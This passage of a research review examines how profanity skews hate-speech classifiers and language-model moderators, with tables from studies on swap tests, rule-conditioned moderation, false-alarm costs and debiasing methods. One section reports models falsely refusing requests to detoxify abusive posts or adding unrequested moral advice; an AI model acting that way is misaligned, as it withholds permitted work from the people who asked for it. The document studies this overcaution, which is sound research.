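No published test seems to replace strong swear words with milder ones and run current language models on both versions. Ferrara and colleagues tested paraphrases, but these changed whole sentences. The closest result for a recent model is that GPT-6 Sol tends to label merely offensive posts as hate speech, but nobody edited those posts, so it isn't clear how much the swear words contributed to the label.

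*"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026) used an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet, to reword each comment twice, once addressing the other person as "you" and once using the third person. Both versions were supposed to keep the original meaning, tone and level of rudeness. Because both were paraphrases, a difference between their labels could not come simply from comparing a human's wording with a machine's. This design could be adapted to test swearing, with one paraphrase keeping the strong word and the other using a milder one. Researchers would have to drop the instruction to keep the same level of rudeness and have people label both versions.

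### Size, reasoning and Llama Guard 3

Ye and colleagues report that adding swear words to harmless texts hurt larger models more. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models ranged only from 8 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen 3 was the only general-purpose family tested in two sizes. Other comparisons also reflect differences in how the companies trained their models.

Asking models to reason step by step reduced the errors from added profanity in the larger models but often increased them in the smaller ones. Ye and colleagues instructed the models to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. This instruction drew attention to swearing, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of reasoning. It would have been useful to compare this prompt with one that had the models identify the target of the remark first.

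They describe Llama Guard 3 as consistently more robust than the other systems. It was the most accurate on harmless profanity and on harmless texts with an added swear word, but it does less well in their charts, which rank the systems by how much their accuracy changed. When the tag replaced keywords in hateful texts, only Perspective lost more accuracy. When the mask replaced them, Llama Guard 3 ranked in the middle.

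It also lost its lead on REACT, a dataset of Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans texts about five target groups, with separate human labels for hate and profanity. The table shows accuracy with no examples in the prompt, averaged over the five groups.

| System | Hateful, not profane | Hateful and profane | Harmless and profane | Harmless, not profane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
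| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

When a text was profane, every system recognised hate more often but also made more mistakes on harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 tied with Qwen 3 14B for the lowest accuracy on harmless profanity. Chance and Chang also found that Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates. Its good results on short English test sentences are therefore weak evidence of how it handles swearing elsewhere.

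Because the categories contain different texts, the gaps can't be used to isolate the effect of the swear words. The human labels are also less certain for harmless profanity, where pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% in the other categories. One of the five groups may have had only 14 texts with harmless profanity, since all its scores are multiples of one fourteenth.

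Several changes made models flag more texts, both hateful and harmless. The larger Qwen model caught more hate than the smaller one, with or without profanity, but made more mistakes on harmless profanity. When Ye and colleagues added labelled examples to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hate without profanity rose from 0.57 to 0.84, while its accuracy on harmless profanity fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Step-by-step reasoning also made Llama 3.1 8B flag more texts, but made Gemma 3 12B flag fewer. Much of the apparent change in dependence on profanity could be a general change in how readily the model answers "hateful".

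### One text under separate rules

A model that follows written instructions should be able to give the same text different labels under different rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, using three rules. The wording rule prohibited sensitive expressions that were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but allowed mild or incidental ones. The intent rule prohibited texts whose writers expressed or encouraged harmful behaviour. The practical-help rule prohibited usable instructions for such behaviour.

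They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, asking about one rule at a time. The results below are for 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments.

| Model | Wording rule: accuracy | Wording rule: recall | Intent rule: accuracy | Intent rule: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
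| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 caught nearly all the comments that broke the wording rule, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. If *u* is the share of comments that broke the rule, then:

*accuracy = u × recall + (1 − u) × share of acceptable comments left alone*

GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 0.63 and a recall of 0.94, so it must have flagged at least 37% of the acceptable comments, whatever share of all comments broke the rule. If that share was 30%, it flagged about half of the acceptable ones.

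Mild swearing caused some of the false alarms. At least one model flagged a post that called a film "a load of shite", although the post contained only one mild swear word and attacked nobody. Under the intent rule, the errors were misses rather than false alarms. GPT-5.2 missed two-thirds of the comments labelled as expressing harmful intent. A moderator with both weaknesses would flag the complaint about the film and miss much politely worded hostility.

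The wording rule had its worst results on Civil Comments. On the other three datasets, GPT-5.2's accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.90. The rule was also ambiguous about strong swearing. Zhang and colleagues intended it to allow the f-word as emphasis in praise, but the prompt didn't mention this case, so a model could reasonably treat one f-word as "explicit" and therefore prohibited.

The labels are a further problem because they came from another language model. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, including how much sensitive language it contained, and a fixed formula turned the scores into labels. A text broke the wording rule if it scored above 2 for sensitive language. The post about the film scored 1, but if GPT-4.1 had given it a 3, flagging it would have counted as correct. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with labels based on GPT-4.1's ratings of sensitive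 language and a cutoff the researchers chose.

Five annotators checked the labels for 200 texts. When there was a clear majority, it agreed with the wording label 82% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time. The sample deliberately included many difficult texts, so agreement on ordinary comments may be higher. Faulty labels alone probably can't explain an accuracy of 0.63, but they make the exact number of false alarms uncertain.

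### False alarms and misses

Hu's *Safety-Flag* counts false alarms and misses separately on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing collections. The items include posts, requests to chatbots and descriptions of immoral actions. The table gives the share of harmless items that each model flagged and the share of harmful items that it missed. The averages for the three guard models exclude the collection of immoral actions.

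| Model | Type | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | General-purpose | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General-purpose | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | General-purpose | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General-purpose | 10% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% |

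Hu doesn't separate profane from non-profane texts, so the table doesn't show how much swearing affected the results. Models produced both false positives and false negatives on texts without profanity. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a writer's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo 2 7B did not flag the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

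The better moderator depends on how common harmful posts are and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hu combines these in a formula, where *h* is the share of posts that are harmful and *k* is how many times worse a miss is:

*cost = (1 − h) × false-alarm rate + h × k × miss rate*

If 1% of posts are harmful, Llama Guard 3 would mislabel about 5% of all posts and WildGuard about 13%. WildGuard becomes the better choice only if missing a harmful post is at least 35 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. About seven in eight of the posts Llama Guard 3 flagged would be harmless. Real posts may produce fewer false alarms, since some of the harmless test items were written to look dangerous.

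The error rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the harmless requests in one collection. The rate fell to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and to 49% when he reworded the instructions but kept the letters the same. This may help explain why the same model flagged only 2% of the harmless, non-profane texts in REACT, although those texts were also very different from the requests. Anyone running a swap test on a prompted model therefore has to use the same prompt for both versions of the text, and should repeat the test with other prompts before drawing conclusions about the model.

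### Swear words and refusals

Platforms can also ask a language model to rewrite an abusive post in milder words. The model may refuse because the post contains abuse, even though the request is to remove it. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) studied these false refusals in nine models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 30B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B, a small Mistral model and Mixtral 8×7B. They asked the models to detoxify about 47,000 English texts from three datasets while preserving each text's meaning. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or added unrequested moral advice.

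Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen 3 30B on the Davidson data to 32.5% for Mixtral on HateXplain, a dataset containing many group names. Swear words appeared in about 50% of the refused texts from Davidson, 60% of those from ParaDetox and 20% of those from HateXplain. Im and colleagues conclude that swear words contributed less to refusals than the toxicity of the text did.

Those percentages can't support the conclusion without knowing how common swear words were in all the texts. If *q* is the share of refused texts that contain a swear word and *b* is the share of all texts that do, then:

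*refusal rate with swear words ÷ refusal rate without = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × [(1 − b) ÷ b]*

For ParaDetox, *q* is about 0.6. If 60% of all ParaDetox texts contain a swear word, the ratio is 1, and models refuse texts with and without swear words equally often. If only 40% do, models refuse texts with swear words 2.25 times as often as other texts. If 80% do, models refuse texts with swear words less than half as often as other texts.

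When Im and colleagues studied the groups that the texts mention, they corrected for how common each category was by dividing its share of the refused texts by its share of the whole dataset. The result was 1.63 for nationality and 1.49 for religion, so texts about these subjects were overrepresented among the refusals. The same calculation for swear words would have shown directly whether texts containing them were overrepresented too.

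Another weakness of the comparison with toxicity is that Im and colleagues measured toxicity with a model from the Detoxify family. A high score may partly reflect swearing, so the two explanations overlap.

In a second experiment with five of the models, Im and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Spanish, attributing refusals largely to swear words. Swear words appeared in more than 30% of the Spanish texts that Qwen 2.5 7B refused and more than 25% of those that Gemma 2 9B refused. Yet these shares are about half of the 60% in ParaDetox, where they considered swear words less important. The French shares were only 4% to 8%, but French texts may contain less swearing, a problem that a swap test would avoid.

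## Ways to reduce dependence on keywords

Developers who train their own classifier can change the training texts, the labels or the training procedure so that swear words affect its predictions less. Users of a prompted model usually can't change what it learned about swear words.

### Synonyms with copied labels

Data augmentation means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. In a simple version, a program replaces some words with synonyms and keeps the original label. If "The damn train is late" is non-hateful, so is "The darn train is late". A classifier trained on both should be less likely to associate either word with hate.

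Replacing words in training examples while keeping the labels goes wrong when the replaced word was the reason for the label. If the program turns "Get lost, you [slur]" into "Get lost, you person" and keeps the label "hateful", the classifier learns from a mislabeled example.

Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, measured how often this happens by reading the first 500 sentences each method produced and counting those whose label was no longer correct. The table covers AskFm, a set of questions and answers labelled for cyberbullying, and HASOC, a set of tweets labelled for hateful or offensive content.

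| Method | AskFm, abusive | AskFm, harmless | HASOC, abusive | HASOC, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Words that BERT predicts from the context | 5.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Translation into another language and back | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Word replacement made the labels of abusive texts wrong several times as often as those of harmless ones, probably because an insult is easier to remove by accident than to create. Most of the mistakes are therefore harmless texts labelled abusive, which teach a classifier to make false positives. In one case, translation removed the word "gay" from a taunt and left an ordinary question, "Wait, why didn't you tell him that?", still labelled as cyberbullying.

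Jahan and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only new sentences whose BERT representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original's. With this filter, at most 0.4% of sentences in these two datasets had the wrong label. For "he is gay", the filter rejected "he is brave" and kept "he is lesbian". But sentences with similar meanings can differ in offensiveness, so the filter would probably also keep a sentence in which "butt" had replaced "ass".

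GPT-3 did best partly because its instructions were to write sentences that matched a given label. Classifiers trained with its sentences had F1 scores 1.4% higher than those trained with the older methods, although only two of the study's five datasets concerned abuse.

*Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* reports a much larger figure, but for a different measure. The researchers trained BERT-family classifiers on human labels and ran them on a large collection of unlabelled tweets, then replaced 30% of the words in each tweet with WordNet synonyms and ran the classifiers again. The predicted label changed for 23.5% of the tweets, in roughly equal numbers from offensive to non-offensive and the other way. One label changed when "whole ass" became "whole butt", and another when translation turned "that damn staircase" into a version with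 the f-word.

Nobody judged whether the correct labels had changed too. A control in the same experiment suggests that many had not. When the researchers only swapped neighbouring words, which leaves the vocabulary almost intact, 23.3% of the predictions changed. Garbled text seems to unsettle these classifiers whether or not it contains new words. If synonyms had altered the correct label in 5% of the tweets, as they did in AskFm's abusive texts, at least 18.5% of the tweets would have had a wrong prediction before or after the edit. (The true share of altered labels was probably higher than 5%, because this program replaced so many words at once.)

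The researchers added the altered tweets to the training data with the classifier's labels for the originals. Compared with adding only the unaltered tweets, also adding versions with synonyms lowered the F1 score in six of ten comparisons and raised it in three, and no drop exceeded 0.7 points. Even this small effect is uncertain because the published scores for synonyms and for swapped words, including the standard deviations, are identical in nine of the ten rows, which looks like a copying error.

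The study proposes replacing an offensive keyword only with another offensive keyword. This would suit a classifier meant to detect any profanity, but it could fail for a hate-speech classifier, because replacing a slur with a general profanity may remove the attack on the group.

### Pairs that people edit and label

People can also edit texts by hand and label the results, which researchers call counterfactually augmented data. An editor changes a text only as much as needed to change its correct label, so the two versions differ mainly in what determines that label.

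For a hate-speech classifier, an editor might change "Those damn immigrants are parasites" to "Those damn ticks are parasites", which should change the label from hateful to non-hateful. Because "damn" is in both versions, it can't help the classifier distinguish them. Pairs whose label should stay the same are also useful, such as "The damn train is late again" and "The darn train is late again", which are both non-hateful.

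Word weights in naive Bayes show how edited pairs work and how they can cause harm. Suppose a developer has 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts, all equally long. "Damn" appears in 40 hateful posts and 10 harmless ones, so its weight is ln 4, or 1.4. "Immigrants" appears in 40 hateful posts and 20 harmless ones, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.7. An editor then writes a harmless version of every hateful post, keeping every "damn".

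| Word | Weight before | Weight if the edits replace the group's name | Weight if the edits keep the name and remove the hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "damn" | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "immigrants" | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Either kind of edit lowers the weight of "damn". But replacing the group's name doubles the weight of "immigrants", because none of the 100 new harmless posts contains that word. The classifier would then be more likely to flag a harmless post about immigrants.

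*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* found this kind of side effect in practice. The researchers trained BERT and logistic regression models with and without edited examples, then tested them on *HateCheck* and on tweets that mention groups or use gendered words. The table shows the results for BERT. For sexism, they used only the *HateCheck* sentences that contain gendered words.

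| Task and test | False positives, without edits → with edits | Misses, without edits → with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, *HateCheck* | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

The edited examples raised the F1 score in all four cases. In three of them, the score rose because the model caught more of the target class, but it also flagged more harmless texts. A developer who looked only at F1 would see an improvement, even though people who mention their own religion or gender would have more posts removed. Part of the change may come from the models flagging more texts of every kind, which a higher threshold could offset, but the study doesn't compare the models at equal false-positive rates.

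The exception is hate speech on *HateCheck*, where both kinds of error fell. The model trained with edits correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the other model flagged. The training examples may have resembled the test, since Vidgen, who helped create *HateCheck*, led the work on them.

The type of edit also mattered. On *HateCheck*, models trained only on edits to identity words had the highest false-positive rates for both tasks. For hate speech, training on a mix of these and other edits, such as adding "not", reduced false positives without lowering F1. None of the experiments concerned swear words, so the drop in the weight of "damn" in the example above is still a prediction.

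In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) took balancing further by using language models to write about 364,000 posts in which each hostile expression appears equally often with every target and under every label. For instance, "are terrorists" follows the names of unprotected groups as often as the names of religious groups. The researchers deliberately included implausible posts, because using only plausible ones would bring the usual associations back.

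When Gemma 2 9B was trained on real posts to mark threatening passages, its F1 score was 73.8 on other real posts but only 56.6 on balanced ones. When it was trained on a similar number of balanced posts instead, it scored 76.1 on balanced posts and 73.0 on real ones. The model trained on real posts had evidently learned which threats usually accompany which targets. Training on balanced posts removed that shortcut and lowered the score on real posts by less than one point.

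The same method could balance "damn" and "shit" across labels, but it depends on the language models writing what the researchers ask for. Calabrese and colleagues generated a separate set of test posts in a similar way, and an expert who checked 800 of them found that only 76% had the correct label.

### Labelling each swear word

Most datasets have one label for a whole text, which doesn't show what a swear word contributed to that label. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022), in *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, labelled the individual swear words instead. Their corpus, SWAD (Swear Words Abusiveness Dataset), contains 2,577 instances from English tweets. A tweet with three swear words appears three times, each time with a different one marked.

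The researchers labelled the swear words themselves, counting one as abusive if it contributed to an insult or attack that the writer intended, but not if the writer was only quoting somebody else's insult. By these rules, about two-thirds of the instances were not abusive. Most of the tweets came from OLID, whose broad definition of "offensive" covers any profanity. In the first round of labelling, 728 of the 1,296 swear words in tweets labelled offensive in OLID were not abusive, including the one in "drunk as shit". Another 52 swear words were abusive but appeared in tweets labelled inoffensive in OLID.

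The annotators agreed moderately to fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 in the first round and 0.52 in the second. Many disagreements were over tweets too short or garbled to interpret.

Pamungkas and colleagues then trained models to predict the label of each swear word. A logistic regression model relied heavily on which swear word appeared, even though its task was to judge how the word was used. Without that information, its F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.56, while removing any other group of features lowered it by at most 0.02. A BERT model that received the tweet with the swear word marked did better, with an accuracy of 81%, but it still missed more than a third of the abusive uses.

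To test whether such predictions help detect abusive texts, the researchers fed them into another BERT classifier as an extra number. When a tweet had several swear words, they tried the lowest, highest and average score. The table shows macro-averaged F1 using the lowest score, which usually worked best.

| Dataset | Target class | BERT alone | With the swear-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | Hate against immigrants and women | 0.459 | 0.482 |
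| AMI, Evalita version | Misogyny | 0.603 | 0.627 |
| AMI, IberEval version | Misogyny | 0.701 | 0.730 |
| Davidson | Hate, offensive, neither | 0.671 | 0.655 |

The gains on the first three datasets are statistically significant but small. On HatEval, the classifier labeled 26.1% of non-hateful tweets correctly, up from 22.5%, so it still flagged almost three-quarters of them. Using the average score instead of the lowest gave a worse result than BERT alone.

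None of the three versions helped on the Davidson data. The dataset distinguishes hate speech from other offensive language, and a swear word can be abusive in both. Pamungkas and colleagues give two tweets that use the same homophobic slur as an insult, one labelled "offensive" and the other "hate speech", so a classifier can't tell the tweets apart just by knowing that the word is abusive.

The extra number also doesn't help the classifier find implicit abuse. A text without swear words gets a score of 0, about the same as a text with clearly harmless swearing, so the score may even lead the classifier to label implicit abuse harmless.

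### Penalising a word's influence

A developer can also leave the texts and labels alone and change the objective that training tries to meet. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this for a list of 25 words that identify groups, such as "muslim", "gay" and "women". They measured each word's influence by hiding it:

*φ(w) = average of [score of the text − score of the text with w hidden]*

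The average runs over many versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the words around *w*. It is meant to capture what the word contributes by itself, whatever its neighbours are. Training normally minimises the classification error alone. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty:

*total loss = classification error + α × sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the text*

α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, a word with an influence of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss, while one with an influence of 0.5 adds 0.025. Training can reduce the loss by making the classifier rely less on the word itself, but the classifier can still use combinations of the word with its context.

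They trained the classifier on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. To test for false positives, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words, assuming that none was hate speech. They compared the penalty with a cruder remedy, deleting the listed words from all texts. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report* (2021).

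| Method | F1 on Gab, original | News accuracy, original | F1 on Gab, repeated | News accuracy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

In both studies, deleting the words prevented the most false alarms on news but made BERT worse at detecting hate. The mild penalty prevented fewer false alarms but didn't make detection worse. In the original study, a penalty ten times as strong raised news accuracy to 90.1 but lowered the F1 score on Gab to 66.7, so a developer has to choose between preventing false alarms and detecting hate. Results varied by several points from run to run, so the small gain in F1 may be due to chance.

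Purohit and colleagues say they reproduced two of four claims, but their tables don't fit that verdict well. They say they did not reproduce the claim that the penalty beats deletion mainly through higher recall, yet in their own runs on Gab, recall rose from 56.0 to 66.2 and precision rose by less than three points. They count the claim of improvement on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, as reproduced, although accuracy on news fell from 91.9 to 90.9 in the Stormfront experiment. On a new set of tweets, the penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4, a much larger gain than in any of the original experiments. The method probably helps on some datasets, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

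Kennedy and colleagues penalised group names but no swear words, so their experiments do not show what happens when a developer penalises "damn" or "shit". They do show that reducing a classifier's reliance on some words can increase its reliance on others. After the penalty had reduced the influence of group names, "bastard" rose 814 places in the ranking of influential words and entered the top 20. This is a mixed result for a hate-speech classifier, because "bastard" is often an insult but does not refer to a group.

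The method also needs someone to write the word list. *Power of Explanations* (2022) describes a version that chooses the words automatically and applies the penalty only during the middle stage of training.

### Training against a swear-word counter

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues ran the most direct test of a way to reduce reliance on swear words. They merged the "abusive" and "hateful" classes in Founta and colleagues' tweets into one class, "toxic". They trained a simple model that could only count swear words, then combined its predictions with RoBERTa's while training RoBERTa. When the counter already gives the right answer, RoBERTa gains little by learning the same thing, so it learns more from the other tweets. After training, they discarded the counter and used RoBERTa alone.

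This reduced false positives on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but it also reduced accuracy on all test tweets from 94.2% to 89.7% and the F1 score from 92.3 to 85.6.

The trade looks worse in tweet counts. On the test set of 12,893 tweets, the lower accuracy means about 590 more errors. The published scores imply that at most about 250 of the 3,236 tweets with swear words were labeled harmless in the dataset, so lowering the false-positive rate by 21 percentage points prevented at most about 53 false positives.

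Some of the 590 new errors may be better judgments than the labels, so they don't prove that the remedy failed. Founta and colleagues' definition of "abusive" included rude language with profanity, so the output of a model that relies less on swearing will differ from many labels even if the model detects attacks well. Zhou and colleagues also found many annotation mistakes in the test set, such as a toxic label on a tweet whose writer was annoyed with himself and used the word "piss". Counting the errors that are better than the labels would require relabelling the tweets under a narrower definition.

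Training against the counter improved results on a separate test of 3,000 sentences, where the toxic ones contain hardly any swear words. A typical example is "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Making a classifier ignore swear words does not teach it to recognise other insults, and none of the models did well on this test.

Zhou and colleagues also tried training on a selected third of the data. Keeping only the tweets that were hard for a model to learn reduced the correlation between swear words and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.58, but false positives on swearing fell only from 64.7% to 62.0%. Keeping only the easy tweets raised the correlation to 0.77, yet false positives fell further, to 60.3%. Weakening the correlation in the training data therefore does not guarantee that the classifier will depend less on keywords.

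### Dialect and corrected labels

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods with changing the labels as ways to reduce errors on African American English (AAE). They took AAE tweets labelled toxic and asked GPT-3 to rewrite them in White-aligned English. "Forget about yo ass", for example, became "forget about you". If a classifier labelled the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless too. This relabelling method uses a swap test to find doubtful labels instead of doubtful predictions.

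The procedure changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Training on the new labels reduced the false positive rate on African American English (AAE) tweets from 16.8% to 12.7%. The rate was 16.1% when training against a dialect detector and 13.7% when training on only the hard tweets. The F1 score fell by less than one point with the new labels.

Zhou and colleagues agreed with 84% of the label changes in a sample of 50. However, they warn against using the method on real platforms because GPT-3 may handle AAE poorly and the classifier that judged the rewritten tweets was trained on the same doubtful labels. Some rewrites also removed swearing unrelated to dialect. For example, GPT-3 replaced the swear word in "Retweet if you [f-word] with this" with "like". Changing that tweet's label makes sense if the target class is abuse, but not if it is any profanity. The researchers recommend that AAE speakers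 or experts do the labelling.

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (published in 2025 but dated December 2020), Iftimie and Zinn tested another approach to dialect. They trained a small classifier to predict a tweet's dialect from RoBERTa's internal representation, and trained RoBERTa to make those predictions fail while still learning the abuse labels.

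At first, this made the dialect guesses much worse but hardly changed the gap in errors between AAE and White-aligned tweets. In the training data, AAE tweets were labeled abusive more often than White-aligned tweets, which were more often labeled normal. The same methods worked better when Iftimie and Zinn selected training tweets so that both dialects had the same mix of labels. The false-positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but the rate for "hateful" rose from 1.5% to between 3.4% and 4.4%, so part of the improvement may only have moved mistakes from one label to another. When they merged "abusive" and "hateful" into a single class, they saw no comparable benefit.

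Balanced selection also matters for swear words. If nearly all training texts with "shit" are abusive, a method that hides the word from the classifier also hides much of the information that predicts the labels. Zhou and colleagues found that their methods failed on the Davidson data, where almost every tweet contains a keyword.

### Which remedy suits which target class

Each remedy depends on an assumption about what the label means. The table gives the likely effects for two target classes, based on their definitions and the experiments above.

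| Remedy | Hate-speech classifier | Classifier for any profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a profanity with a milder one and copy the label | Usually safe | Safe only if the new word also counts as profanity |
| Replace a slur and copy the label | Risky, since the slur may be the only attack on the group | Safe only if a profanity or slur remains |
| Penalise the influence of general profanity | Likely to reduce false positives | Harmful, since profanity defines the class |
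| Penalise the influence of slurs | May help with reclaimed slurs but miss attacks | Harmful, for the same reason |
| Label each swear word as abusive or not | Helps somewhat, but leaves out who the target is | Unnecessary |

A classifier for degrees of offensiveness falls between the two. It should respond to the difference between "crap" and "shit", since readers do, but also to the surrounding text. Removing the influence of swear words would discard real information, but a swear word shouldn't outweigh the rest of the text either. For this purpose, comments with graded scores, such as those in Ruddit, seem a better basis than any of the remedies above, especially if people also scored versions of them with milder words.

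### Separate outputs for profanity, abuse and hate

Much of this conflict arises because a single label is used for several purposes. A classifier could instead return three scores, and the platform could decide which ones matter.

| Text | Profanity | Abuse | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The damn train is late again" | Yes | No | No |
| "You are useless and nobody here likes you" | No | Yes | No |
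| "Immigrants are a lower sort of human" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Those damn immigrants are parasites" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forum for adults could ignore the profanity score and a forum for children could act on all three scores, without either having to retrain the classifier. Swap tests would also be easier to interpret, because replacing "damn" with "darn" in these texts should change at most the profanity score.

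The profanity output could come from a word list, perhaps with a check for words like "bird" that are usually harmless. Depending on keywords is acceptable for this output because it is supposed to detect them.

The other two outputs are harder, and the failure of the swear-word score on the Davidson data shows why two categories are not enough. A classifier that separates harmless from abusive swearing still has to identify whether the target is a protected group. Calabrese and colleagues' data has separate labels for the parts of a post that express hostility and the parts that name its target. "Artists are parasites" contains a dehumanising comparison, but it is not hate speech because artists are not a protected group. A moderator can inspect each part of such an answer but cannot tell from a single score of 0.8 whether the hostility, the target or a swear word produced it.

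A classifier with separate outputs needs training data with a separate label for each. The tweets in OLID have labels for offensiveness, and AbuseEval adds labels for abuse to the same tweets. The REACT dataset that Ye and colleagues used has human labels for both hate and profanity. If a developer trained all three outputs on texts gathered by searching for slurs, the scores would probably rise and fall together, because the same words would predict all of them.

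Perspective, which has long offered several scores, shows the value and limits of this design. Its "identity attack" score was correct for nearly all the harmless profanity in *HateCheck*, but in Chance and colleagues' collection it stayed fairly high for every post with the n-word, even the friendly ones.
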